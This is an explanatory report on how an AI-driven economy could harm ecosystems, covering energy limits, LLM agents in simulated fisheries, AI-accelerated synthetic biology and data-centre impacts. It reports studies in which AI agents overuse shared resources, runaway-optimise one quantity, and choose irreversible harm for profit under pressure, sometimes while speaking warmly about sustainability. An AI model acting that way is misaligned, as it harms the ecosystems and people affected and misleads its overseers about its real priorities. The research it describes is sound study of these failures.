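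*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* no longer assumes existing technology and considers very thin solar panels that last only a year. With these, the energy supply could in principle double within weeks, and covering all the world's land would yield about 6,000 TW. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run short at around 100 TW, and those of tin at around 1,000 TW, though some substitutes are available. Supplying 1,000 TW would also require 884 million of the 980 million tonnes of copper in known reserves.

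These calculations test whether machines could get enough materials, but they don't estimate the damage to rivers and soil from getting them. At 100 TW, the panels would cover about 2.5 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Algeria. They would need 88 million tonnes of copper, and miners typically process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. They would also need 6 million tonnes of lead, which is more than the world's mines produce in a year, and the panels would wear out after twelve months. Unless the owners recycled nearly all of the lead, toxic waste would be a problem long before heat was, because the panels would add at most about 0.25 W/m² of heat at 100 TW.

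### Which limit comes first

Which physical limit comes first depends on the source of energy. An economy that runs on fossil fuels would be limited by carbon dioxide before waste heat. Each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide causes about 0.45 °C of warming. If today's mix of fuels supplied 510 TW, it would emit nearly a trillion tonnes a year, adding more than 0.4 °C every year, while warming from waste heat would level off at about 0.8 °C in total. The coal resources that Nachtrieb and Smith list would last about 36 years at that rate, so fuel would not run out in time to prevent this warming.

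If industry ran on solar power, land use and pollution would become problems before heat did. Deserts could have enough room for the panels for a long time, but the mines, factories and discarded panels would still do damage, and farmland would be at risk wherever machine owners could outbid farmers for it.

Waste heat could come first only with nuclear power, and probably only with fusion. At 510 TW, known uranium resources would last ordinary reactors about four months. Reactors that breed their own fuel could extend that to decades, but of the sources Nachtrieb and Smith list, only fusion fuel from seawater could support much more growth.

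Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario is physically possible, but only barely. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that 12 °C of warming would make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for people. Waste heat could cause that much warming if energy use reached about 7,700 TW, some 380 times today's level. An economy that doubled every year would reach that level in eight or nine years, but it would need fusion power on an enormous scale, and no fusion plant operates commercially today.

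Politics could stop growth before any of these limits does. Governments decide who may open a mine, build a power line or cover a valley with panels, and an industrial boom would be much harder to hide than a pathogen. Binder doubts that governments would keep restricting growth, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer and better armed than its neighbours. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, an interview with Binder, also covers why competition makes restraint unstable. The ozone agreement shows that countries can give up something profitable together, but the chemicals it banned had substitutes and offered no military advantage.

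Political limits are still the most likely to take effect first, and the only ones that could stop growth before it did serious damage. They would have to take effect early. If energy use doubled every year, the heat output that eventually causes 0.8 °C of warming would have been only an eighth as large three years earlier, and its effect would have been too small to distinguish from the warming that greenhouse gases already cause.

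## Experiments with AI agents that manage shared natural resources

If AI systems ran most of the economy, they would decide how many fish to catch and how much timber to cut. They might take less than they could, even if no government required it. Researchers have tested for this restraint in simulations where AI agents share a renewable resource and have to avoid using it up.

### A lake that refills

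Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim, the simulation that several later experiments extend. Five agents, all running on the same language model, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double in number, up to the lake's limit:

next month's stock = 2 × (this month's stock − total catch), up to a maximum of 100

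If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. A run lasts at most twelve months. The instructions explain the rules without encouraging either greed or cooperation.

Five agents can each take at most 10 tons from a full lake without shrinking it. The table compares this with taking 12 tons each.

| | 10 tons each | 12 tons each |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 100 − 50 = 50, which doubles to 100 | 100 − 60 = 40, which doubles to 80 |
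| Month 2 | 100 − 50 = 50, which doubles to 100 | 80 − 60 = 20, which doubles to 40 |
| Month 3 | 100 − 50 = 50, which doubles to 100 | The agents take the last 40 and the fishery collapses |
| Total catch after three months | 150 | 160 |
| Total catch after twelve months | 600 | 160 |

If each agent takes the extra 2 tons, the group harvests 10 tons more over three months but 440 tons less over the year. Even a completely selfish agent would do better by holding back, provided the others did too.

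GovSim has two other settings with the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds share 100 hectares of pasture, and each sheep eats a hectare a month. In the other, factory owners share a river, and each pallet of goods pollutes 1 per cent of the water.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, running each five times in each setting. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all twelve months in 8 of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in only 1. Several weaker models took all 100 units in the first month, before the agents could talk.

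Much of this looks like bad reasoning rather than greed. When Piatti and colleagues asked models individually how much to harvest, even the best chose a sustainable amount only about 30 per cent of the time. Models that were better at working out the sustainable limit also kept the resource going for longer. Discussion helped, and without it the four best models overused the resource by about 22 per cent.

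It also helped to tell each agent that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. This extended survival by four months on average. Piatti and colleagues connect the result to "universalization", the moral habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the agents also learned the sustainable limit this way and no longer had to calculate it, so the improvement could have come from the number rather than from the moral reasoning.

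Piatti and colleagues did not run the game with people, so the results can't show whether AI agents manage a lake worse than people would.

### Newer models

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per model. Each original model passed or failed as it had in the first study. Among the models they added, DeepSeek-V3 kept the fish population from collapsing for twelve months and caught 99.5 per cent of the maximum sustainable total. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month, but managed it perfectly once the prompt included the universalization sentence.

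Curvo and colleagues also changed the story but kept the arithmetic the same. Instead of sharing fish, the agents shared a house and had to remove rubbish before the house became unliveable. Most of the models that had emptied the lake kept the house habitable for the full twelve months. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models may try harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. They also noticed that the agents discussed taking turns, which they never did in the fishery, perhaps because people so often share chores this way. Under either explanation, a model's failure in the fishery is weak evidence about how it would treat a forest.

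Real fisheries would probably have agents from several companies. When Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o-mini agent with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, the others persuaded it to catch less, and the lake's fish stock lasted the year. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, the stock lasted the year in only one of three runs.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher version of the game. Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round and drops out for good if its catch and savings can't cover that. Five agents need 35 units a round, and a full lake of 100 can supply 50. Even so, only 21 of 40 runs lasted twelve rounds with nobody starving, and in 11 the whole community failed.

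Rehm then gradually reduced the lake's capacity to 56 units, which can supply 28 units a round, enough for four agents but not five. One agent starving therefore does not prove that the agents were greedy. Four agents could have lived off the lake indefinitely, but in 80 per cent of runs the community did not last the twelve rounds.

In some runs the agents could also write laws, as short computer programs, and vote on them. With plenty of fish, lawmaking raised the share of runs without starvation from 52.5 to 75 per cent, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for testing several effects. With too few fish, laws made almost no difference. The agents often proposed expelling a member so that the rest could live within the limit, but they passed only 1.6 per cent of the laws whose preview named the victim, a reluctance many people would approve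 of.

Extended reasoning and a starting fund helped more. Extended reasoning raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent when fish were scarce, and reduced Rehm's measure of overfishing from 58 to 35 per cent. A starting fund of 100 units raised survival by the same amount, mostly because the agents shared it out and no agent had to leave.

The original finding therefore only partly holds. Strong models have been able to run the simple fishery since 2024, and incompetence is likely to matter less as models improve. But Rehm's models still often failed when fish were plentiful and nearly always failed when fish were scarce, though none of these models is among the strongest of late 2026. The failures under scarcity are more worrying because many real ecosystems are already in decline.

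In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four AI agents share a reserve of renewable electricity, and each is instructed only to keep its own supply running. They overuse the reserve, which the paper describes as self-defeating because each agent will need it later. The thousand farms that share one aquifer have the same problem.

### Failures that appear late

Twelve rounds is a short test of how well an agent manages a fishery. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) ran single agents for 100 steps, ten times per model, on four simple tasks. It tested only Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both small models from 2024.

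In the harvesting task, the stock grows by this rule:

next stock = (stock − harvest + 1)^1.1, up to a maximum of 20

At a full stock of 20, an agent can take 5 units at every step, because the growth rule adds 1 to the 15 units left and raises the result to the power of 1.1, which gives about 21 and refills the stock. In one run, GPT-4o mini let the stock fill up and then took 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation, an average of 3, so it wasted food that would have grown back. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much and slowed the regrowth. But the "+ 1" in the rule means that something always grows back, so this task can reveal poor management but not extinction.

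The more alarming failures came in a task that required keeping two quantities near a target of 100 while both drifted at random. Both models mostly succeeded when they had only one quantity to manage, but with two they often began well and then pushed one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini raised its additions by 5 at a time until the second quantity was almost 11,000 above target. Under the task's rules, that step earned it 325 points and had about 110,000 deducted.

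A third task rewarded balanced growth in two totals. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started out balanced, but from the eleventh step on it put everything into one total. A hint about balance improved performance but didn't eliminate the failures. Summarising their work in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta say that models that switch in this way usually don't recover.

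The models may be copying the pattern of their recent actions instead of responding to the state of the task, or training may have left them with a tendency to maximise. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish examples of failures rather than overall rates, so it is unclear how common the worst ones were. A thermostat can do the two-quantity task, and a current AI agent could write a program for it in a few seconds. The result still matters for testing, because some of the runs that later went wrong would have passed a trial that stopped after forty steps.

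### Penalties for side effects

In all these tests, the agent has a reason to conserve the resource because its goal depends on using more of it later. A logging agent has no such reason to protect the owls in the trees. Research on "side effects" covers damage to things that aren't part of an agent's goal.

In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments. In one, an agent has to reach a goal, and the shortest route pushes a box into a corner from which it can never be moved. The agent's reward doesn't depend on the box, but a hidden score counts the damage. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) extended this software with several biologically themed tests. In one of these, food grows back more slowly as it becomes scarce, and never returns if the agent eats the last of it.

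SafeLife, by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley (2019), used a simulated world closer to an ecosystem. The world is a grid of cells that live, die and form patterns by fixed rules. The agent builds or removes certain patterns, and the test measures how much the agent disturbs the others compared with a world in which it did nothing.

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, turns that comparison into a penalty:

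adjusted score = task score − weight × average change in the agent's ability to achieve other goals

Suppose a robot earns 10 points if it drains a pond to shorten its route and 8 if it goes round (the numbers are invented). Its other possible goals are catching fish, collecting water and reaching the far bank. Draining the pond cuts its ability to do each of the first two from 10 to 0 and raises its ability to do the third from 5 to 9. The average change is (10 + 10 + 4) ÷ 3 = 8, because gains count as well as losses, partly to discourage an agent from gathering power. Going round changes these abilities by an average of 1. The robot's score is its points minus the average change multiplied by a weight. With a weight of 0.5, draining scores 10 − 4 = 6 and going round scores 8 − 0.5 = 7.5, so the robot goes round. With a weight of 0.2, the scores are 8.4 and 7.8, so it drains the pond.

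Turner and colleagues later found that the method avoided many side effects in SafeLife with a modest loss of performance, even when they generated the other goal at random. A real ecosystem would be much harder to protect this way.

If the penalty is based on a comparison with doing nothing, an agent that lets a dying lake die receives no penalty. Comparing the lake with its original state instead would penalise the agent for the effects of droughts and seasons. The agent can also kill a soil fungus without penalty if none of the other goals used in the penalty depends on it, and biologists don't know every species that a forest needs. Some damage appears only years after the action that caused it, so penalising the agent at the right time would require a good forecast of the ecosystem.

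The penalty would also fail to protect the aquifer, because each farm's irrigation agent would change almost nothing by pumping, compared with leaving its pump off.

### Ecosystems against profit

Current language models usually give the environmentally sound answer to an obvious question. In *Beyond the greenwash*, Northen and Wang (2026) tested whether models still do so under pressure. Each of their 40 scenarios includes an option that benefits everyone and one that does irreversible harm for a short-term gain. Six versions of the instructions apply increasing pressure, for example by making one business metric the only objective, threatening to shut the model down, or telling it to ignore side effects.

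The score is roughly the share of 22 especially irreversible scenarios in which the model picks the harmful option, averaged over the six pressure levels. Scores for 21 commercially available models ranged from 0, for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, to 0.927. In a separate run, the open model Qwen3-30B never chose the harmful option at the two lowest pressure levels but did so 77 per cent of the time at the highest.

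Northen and Wang then trained that model further on a small collection of documents, including World Bank evaluations of development projects. The lightest training cut the 77 per cent to under 5 per cent. The heaviest cut it only to 32 per cent, which they had not expected. They also told the untrained model to talk warmly about sustainability but base its decisions on the near-term business figure. It then chose irreversible harm in 91 per cent of cases even without further pressure, while the lightly trained model mostly resisted.

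The ranking calls for caution because Northen and Wang scored each model only once and keep the scenarios secret. They also used Claude models throughout the project and had AI write the scenarios under human direction, which they acknowledge could favour Claude. Changing only the software library lowered the untrained model's score from 0.250 to 0.196. Northen and Wang also conclude that most leading models state concern for nature but abandon it under pressure, but their check found a gap between words and choices in six models and no gap in five. The other ten gave no usable rating of their concern.

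The main test is also easier than many real decisions, because every scenario has an option that is good for everyone. In a separate set of scenarios, where helping people, nature or the AI system could mean harming another of the three, even the lightly trained model chose a harmful option in about 31 per cent of cases at low pressure. Northen and Wang have not yet worked out which of the three it harmed.

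Northen and Wang's earlier paper, *Bioalignment* (2026), used a less direct measure. Models estimated the chance of success and the payoff of biological and synthetic solutions to engineering problems, and a betting formula turned those estimates into a preference. Northen and Wang acknowledge that teaching a model to see biology as useful probably won't make it a better steward of the planet. For example, a model could rate spider silk highly as a material and still approve a plan to clear the forest where the spiders live.

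The pressure test is the most relevant of these experiments to businesses, because a company chooses its agents' instructions. Piatti and colleagues found something similar when a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined a group of GPT-4o agents. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 per cent. A more capable model would calculate the sustainable catch correctly, but its owner could still tell it to exceed it.

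### Simulated lakes and real ones

GovSim's lake is far easier to manage than a real fishery. The agents know exactly how many fish there are and how fast they multiply. A stock that has fallen to 6 tons can refill the lake in five months if everyone stops fishing. Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992, and the stock had still not fully recovered three decades later. Before the collapse, scientists had overestimated the number of cod, an error GovSim's agents cannot make. The simulations also leave out other species, weather, and poachers.

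Some of these simplifications make the agents look better than they would in practice, but others make them look worse. A real fishing company, for example, has accountants, regulators and years of records, and its agent could use ordinary stock-assessment software instead of guessing. Companies already use AI in farming and extraction, but none of these experiments put an agent in charge of a real fishery, forest or farm, and the main AI companies' safety frameworks don't require such a test.

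Researchers could run a more realistic test without endangering a real fishery. They could give agents the survey data from a fishery that collapsed, one season at a time, and compare the catch limits the agents set with those that regulators chose. Researchers would need to disguise the names and dates, since the models' training data probably includes accounts of the collapse.

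## Laboratory work on new organisms and chemicals

AI-assisted research is the most direct physical route from AI to ecosystem-wide harm. It could add something new to a lake, such as a microbe that nothing eats or a chemical that hardly breaks down, whereas an AI agent that manages a fishery badly can only deplete what is already there. Ending the research would not remove the microbe or chemical. Unlike the farmland scenario, this route doesn't require a robot economy or a change in land ownership.

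Most pollution stays in proportion to what people release, but organisms copy themselves. A single cell that divided once a day, unchecked, would have more than a billion descendants after thirty days. Hunger, predators and disease stop nearly every such population, so the concern is an organism that escapes most of these checks.

Chemicals don't multiply, but long-lasting ones build up. If releases are steady, the total eventually levels off:

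amount in the environment = yearly release × average lifetime

Suppose factories release 1,000 tonnes of a substance a year. If it lasts a week on average, the amount in the environment will never exceed about 19 tonnes. If it lasts a century, the amount climbs towards 100,000 tonnes, and more than a third of that would remain a hundred years after the factories closed.

New organisms and chemicals can cause harm without an attacker. A company might release a microbe to clean up an oil spill, or sell a coating that customers want because it never wears off. AI companies' safety frameworks concentrate on biological weapons, so a request to make a soil microbe hardier could look harmless.

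### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms, including mirror-image proteins and DNA. Nobody has made one, and *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) describes mirror life as strictly hypothetical.

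In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror organisms. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) called for broad discussion of what to do next, but said that mirror bacteria and other mirror organisms "should not be created", according to *The story of mirror life* (2025). Two of the 38 later wrote for Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology. That makes the warning more credible, since scientists seldom campaign against their own research goals.

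The warning covers plants and animals as well as people because the immune systems of all three recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, and the enzymes that break those molecules down have to fit them. Mirror molecules might not fit. The same mismatch could protect a mirror bacterium from the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check. In *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, McCarty and Moorhouse quote the 300-page technical report that accompanied the warning, which claims that such organisms could "directly drive vulnerable plant and animal species to extinction". According to the report, they could also spread quickly across the world and fatally infect people.

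These claims come from reasoning about known biology, since there is no mirror organism to observe. The mismatch could also cause a mirror bacterium to grow slowly or starve, because much of the food around it would have the wrong handedness. Scientists can study mirror molecules safely, but they couldn't fully determine how a mirror organism would behave in soil or in a body without making one. McCarty and Moorhouse accept that the risks are uncertain and conclude that it is best not to find out by making one.

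Scientists agree much less about timing. The two scientists in Think Global Health say mirror bacteria could be 10 to 30 years away. *The story of mirror life* gives a range of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many steps turn out to be difficult. Jack Szostak, one of the 38, thinks mirror bacteria are probably some way off but adds that if only a few parts are hard, "who knows?"

AI could make it possible to create a mirror cell sooner. EBSA's *Keeping pace with synthetic biology* (2026) reports on a forum whose contributors considered the merging of AI with laboratory automation the most striking development since 2023. They pointed to "biofoundries", automated laboratories in which AI helps design, build and test new biological systems with much less human involvement. This evidence concerns synthetic biology in general and doesn't show how much sooner anyone could make a mirror cell.

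The effect would depend on which work is slow. Suppose a project needs ten years of design followed by ten years of laboratory work (the numbers are invented). If AI makes design ten times faster, the project still takes eleven years. If automation also doubles the speed of the laboratory work, it takes six. Once design is quick, almost all the remaining delay is in the laboratory, so further improvements in AI's designs save little time.

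Since the warning, debate has largely shifted to which research to stop. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed it, told *Nature* in 2025 that nearly everyone agrees creating mirror life is a bad idea. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes a campaign by some scientists to ban the research or restrict it heavily. But mirror molecules alone can't reproduce, and a ban that included them could forgo more effective medicines. If the ban covered only finished organisms, researchers could still complete nearly every step towards making one. Ireland reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than it might seem.

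Detection might help with enforcement. In *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, Nield (2026) reported in November on a possible way to detect mirror life. Early detection could let a laboratory contain a leak, but detection would help less once the organism was reproducing in soil across a continent.

### Designing an organism and predicting what it will do

A biofoundry can find out fairly quickly whether a design works in the laboratory. Even a low success rate may be enough, because it can test many designs. If one design in 200 works and the laboratory tests 1,000, it gets five working organisms (these numbers are invented too). The tests would not show what those organisms would do in a river.

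That is much harder to predict because an organism's success depends on its surroundings. A river contains a vast number of other species, and conditions change with the seasons. Microbes also evolve and can pick up genes from one another, so the organism that spreads may differ from the one that people released. A field trial can reveal some of this, but a small trial could miss a rare event that becomes likely after a large release. The trial would also cause an accident if the organism spread from the test site.

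Introducing an organism to a new place can do harm even when the organism itself is not new. Toads brought to Australia became invasive and killed northern quolls, small marsupials that ate them and could not tolerate their poison. Studying the toads in their native habitat would have shown that they were poisonous, but not which animals on another continent would die from eating them. The effects of AI-designed organisms would be even harder to predict, because there would be no native habitat in which to study them.

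A United Nations expert group considered AI-designed organisms in May 2026. Its *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology* (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2026) lists AI's ability to make organisms more competitive as both a benefit and a danger. A highly competitive microbe could be useful in a closed tank but harmful if it escaped. The group also worried that automation would reduce human oversight, that risk assessors could not check designs without understanding how an AI had arrived at them, and that development could outpace regulation and the ability to detect problems.

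The list is a useful record of what specialists worry about, but it contains no estimate of how likely any of this is. The group had chosen five priority topics and ran out of time after the first, AI. It didn't reach artificial cells and synthetic genomics, the topic closest to mirror life. Twenty-eight experts attended, and six had declared potential conflicts of interest. One worked for a biotechnology company, for example, and another held a patent on gene drives, which push an engineered trait through a wild population. The convention's secretariat decided that none of these interests justified excluding anyone.

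### New chemicals and the pace of assessment

The world is already over the planetary boundary for "novel entities", which sets the limit for inadequately tested synthetic chemicals at zero. The boundary measures a lack of testing as much as damage, so it is weak evidence of how much harm chemicals are doing now. If regulators tested every chemical on the market and found them all harmless, the indicator would return to zero without any change in nature. The case for the boundary is that some damage becomes visible only after a substance has spread everywhere, as with the refrigerants that thinned the ozone layer. Testing whether those refrigerants poisoned people or fish would have missed the problem, because the damage happened high in the atmosphere.

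AI could widen the gap between invention and testing even if it speeds up both:

yearly growth in untested substances = new substances released − substances assessed

Suppose companies release 300 new substances a year and regulators assess 100.

| | Released per year | Assessed per year | Added to the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| AI triples releases | 900 | 100 | 800 |
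| AI triples releases and assessments | 900 | 300 | 600 |

In the last row, AI has helped regulators and industry equally, but the backlog still grows three times as fast as before. To keep it growing by only 200 a year, regulators would have to assess 700 substances a year, seven times as many as before. They could also require companies to wait for test results before selling a substance, so that untested substances don't accumulate.

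Those numbers are invented, and large counts of AI-discovered materials would be a poor substitute for them, because a substance that exists only as a computer prediction can't pollute anything. Somebody has to find a way to make it, build a factory and find buyers, and most candidates will never get that far. The relevant number for the environment is how many extra substances AI brings into large-scale production.

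AI can also help to identify dangerous organisms and chemicals. The UN experts list better predictive modelling for risk assessments among its potential benefits, and the same idea applies to chemicals. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of new substances are harmful and a screening model catches 90 per cent of those. Without the model, 1,000 new substances would include 50 harmful ones. With it, companies could develop 3,000 and only 15 harmful ones would get through, so the environment would be safer despite the much faster pace of invention.

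The result depends on companies using the screening model and acting on its findings, and on new harms resembling old ones. A model trained on data about poisoned fish would be good at predicting which substances poison fish, but that data would not have helped it flag a refrigerant that destroyed ozone.

### Benefits and containment

Some engineered organisms already reduce the pressure on wild ones. The UN experts' examples include a laboratory-made replacement for a substance that companies take from horseshoe crabs, and an antimalarial drug that no longer has to come entirely from a plant. Microbes also turn industrial waste gases into ethanol. All of this production can take place in closed equipment, so the benefits don't require releasing an organism.

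Many of the beneficial uses still in development do require release into the environment. The group lists microbes that break down oil or plastic, gene drives against invasive species, and self-spreading vaccines for wildlife. It also suggests that engineered bacteria might one day break down mirror life, which would mean releasing one new organism to destroy another. A self-spreading vaccine could reach animals that vets can't catch, but any mistake in it would also spread.

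The experts stressed that their examples did not come from a formal assessment and that they disagreed about what counted as a current benefit. They also rejected an independent study prepared for their meeting, partly because its survey had too few respondents. Third World Network (TWN), a campaign group, called the experts' report a "reality check". There is little systematic evidence yet on either the benefits or the dangers of release.

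Containment could make some releases safer. One method is a "suicide" genetic circuit, which kills the organism under set conditions, such as when it leaves the place where it is meant to work. If the circuit fails in one cell in a million and a company releases ten billion cells, about 10,000 survive, and their descendants may inherit the fault. Adding a second circuit with the same failure rate reduces the expected number of survivors to 0.01, but only if the two fail independently. A single mutation that disables both would undo most of that protection.

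A closed tank is a simpler safeguard, and it doesn't require anyone to predict how an ecosystem would respond. But people make mistakes with tanks, so containment makes more sense for an organism that would probably die outside than for a mirror bacterium, where one escape might be enough to cause serious harm.

### International rules

The Convention on Biological Diversity is the main treaty forum for engineered organisms in the environment. Its members have noted an expert conclusion that the organisms synthetic biology had produced by then resembled the "living modified organisms" already covered by the convention's Cartagena Protocol on biosafety. Existing rules therefore cover much of today's work. An organism unlike anything in nature would be harder to assess under these rules, because risk assessors usually start by comparing a modified organism with its unmodified relative.

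Governments have moved slowly on AI. TWN traces the process to 2018, when they agreed that new developments in synthetic biology needed regular review. They set up a procedure in 2022, and experts assessed the use of AI and machine learning, among other topics, before the 2024 conference. That conference created another group, which met in May 2026 and produced the list of benefits and dangers.

In August 2026 negotiators sent a draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), to the October conference in Yerevan, Armenia. Governments had not agreed on whether to create a new expert group that could study AI further or declare such a group unnecessary. They also had not agreed on a paragraph urging them to take a precautionary approach to research and release. The draft would not have banned any type of organism or required AI companies to test their models.

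Governments adopted decisions in Yerevan on synthetic biology, invasive species and assessing the risks of modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). Money dominated the talks, and Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), a long summary of the outcomes, has no separate section on synthetic biology. The next conference is in Quito in 2028. The August draft also asked for a review of all the convention's work on synthetic biology since 2010, to be ready for the conference after Quito, and an AI-run laboratory could go through a great many designs before then.

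The International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments and conservation groups, has adopted a policy on synthetic biology and nature conservation. The policy can influence what conservationists support, but it doesn't have the force of a treaty. The convention has more legal weight, but it leaves enforcement to national governments, and the United States has never joined it. American rules therefore matter most for a laboratory in California.

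## What deployed AI is already doing to ecosystems and resources

AI already affects air, land and water through the data centres that run it and the industries that use it. The review *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* divides these effects into three layers. Suppose an oil company uses an AI model to look for new reserves. The electricity that runs the model is part of AI's direct footprint, and the oil the company finds is an effect of what people use AI for. If the extra oil makes petrol cheaper and people put off buying electric cars, that is a system-wide effect.

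Each layer is harder to measure than the one before. An inspector can meter a data centre's electricity, but to measure AI's effect on an oilfield, researchers have to estimate how much oil the company would have produced without AI. To measure system-wide effects, they have to estimate how a whole economy would have developed without it. That may be why only 11 per cent of the review's 523 environmental studies look at system-wide effects. Energy use and carbon dioxide account for 72 per cent, and fewer than 5 per cent consider water.

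### Power, land and emissions

Data centres still add very little to the planet's heat and carbon dioxide, but some pollute the air nearby. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) describes an air pollution hotspot that crossed a state border. In August and September 2026 the site had up to 63 turbines with a capacity of 1.7 gigawatts, and about 87 per cent of that capacity lacked the catalytic equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from exhaust. Power stations have used this equipment for decades, so regulators could require it here too.

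Data centres also take farmland. According to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026), Meta and Google sites in Nebraska each cover about 364 hectares of former agricultural land. A site that drew a steady gigawatt from solar power would need roughly another 25 square kilometres for panels. Ten thousand such sites would use half as much power as humanity does today, but they and their panels would cover an area equal to less than 2 per cent of the world's cropland. The farmland scenario would require an industry many times larger.

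Technology companies report rising emissions. Schön and colleagues cite Google's report that its emissions were 51 per cent higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite more efficient equipment and larger purchases of renewable power. That figure covers the whole company, so AI caused only part of the increase.

### Do data centres warm their surroundings?

*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues, 2026) is the source of a widely reported claim that data centres warm the land around them by about 2 °C. The study covered 8,472 data centres outside dense urban areas. It used satellite readings from 2004 to 2024 to compare each site's land surface temperature after the data centre opened with its average over the five years before. The average rise was 2.07 °C, and individual sites ranged from 0.3 to 9.1 °C. The study also found a rise of 1 °C as far as 4.5 kilometres away, and estimated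 that the warming could affect more than 340 million people.

The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group, such as warehouses that opened at the same time. The blogger Masley argues that the satellites mostly recorded the heat of roofs and paving, which can be 20 °C hotter than grass in sunshine. Each satellite reading covers a square 500 metres across, so putting buildings and car parks on a tenth of it would raise the average by 2 °C even if the remaining grass got no warmer.

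Masley also calculates how much the servers' waste heat could contribute. A large data centre gives off about 100 megawatts. Spread over a circle 1.6 kilometres in radius, that is 12.5 W/m², which would warm the ground by about 1 °C if all the heat reached it. Marinoni and colleagues found a rise of about 1.5 °C over that distance. But most of the heat rises and blows away, and Masley estimates that waste heat could explain only 1 to 3 per cent of the warming. Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, adds that most of the sites used only 10 to 20 megawatts. Judge works for the Uptime Institute, which serves the data centre industry, but the arithmetic is sound.

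The timing remains unexplained. The temperature jumps in the month a data centre opens, but builders lay the roofs and car parks earlier, and operators usually add servers gradually. Masley calls the jump "a deep mystery". Random errors in the recorded opening dates can't explain the sudden jump, because they would make the average rise look more gradual.

Better evidence comes from Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026). Between June and October 2025, researchers drove cars fitted with thermometers around four data centres in the Phoenix area, measuring air temperature upwind and downwind at the same time. Downwind air was 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer on average and up to 2.2 °C warmer at most, and they could detect the difference up to about 500 metres away. So data centres do warm nearby air, but over a much smaller area than the satellite study suggests. Even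 one degree matters in a city as hot as Phoenix, partly because people then run their air conditioners more, which heats the streets further.

### Farms, oilfields and recycling plants

Schön and colleagues' three case studies are about what people use AI for. Each draws on only two interviews, so the studies can be used to explain how harm might happen but not to estimate how often it does.

In farming, one expert expected AI to cut the cost of growing crops and so encourage overproduction, as in the aquifer example. The training data could also cause harm because it comes mostly from wealthy farms. Small farmers who grow local crops may get poor advice or switch to crops that are better represented in the data. When a region grows fewer kinds of crop, one disease can destroy a larger share of the harvest. The other expert described a similar gap in wildlife data. Volunteers record birds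 where there are roads and paths, so large areas of the map of Germany are blank. A planner who relied on a model trained on those records could approve building in a rich habitat that nobody had surveyed. Both experts mostly described dangers they foresee, and neither gave measurements of damage.

The two oil and gas experts said that companies now use AI at every stage from exploration to refining, and also to detect leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. Both thought the main effect was to increase production. In one of their examples, India's Oil and Natural Gas Corporation used AI to choose three drilling sites, and all three wells were productive. This is weak evidence of how much AI helped, because if half of the company's wells succeeded without AI, it would still get three successes in a row one time in eight.

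The experts' larger worry is that AI will keep fossil fuels competitive for longer. Suppose an oilfield costs $60 a barrel to run and the oil price falls to $57 (the numbers are invented). The owner would normally close it, but if AI cuts costs by 10 per cent, to $54, the field stays open. The company may use less energy per barrel and report that as an environmental gain, but the field produces oil that would otherwise have stayed in the ground. World production rises by less than the field's output, because the extra oil pushes some other producers out of the market.

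One expert also described a loop in which AI helps to extract gas that data centres then burn. The turbine site is a measured example of data centres burning gas, but the case study relies on the interviews for AI's effect on gas supply. The same expert said that technology companies leave their services to oil and gas companies out of their climate accounts, so outsiders can't easily check that effect.

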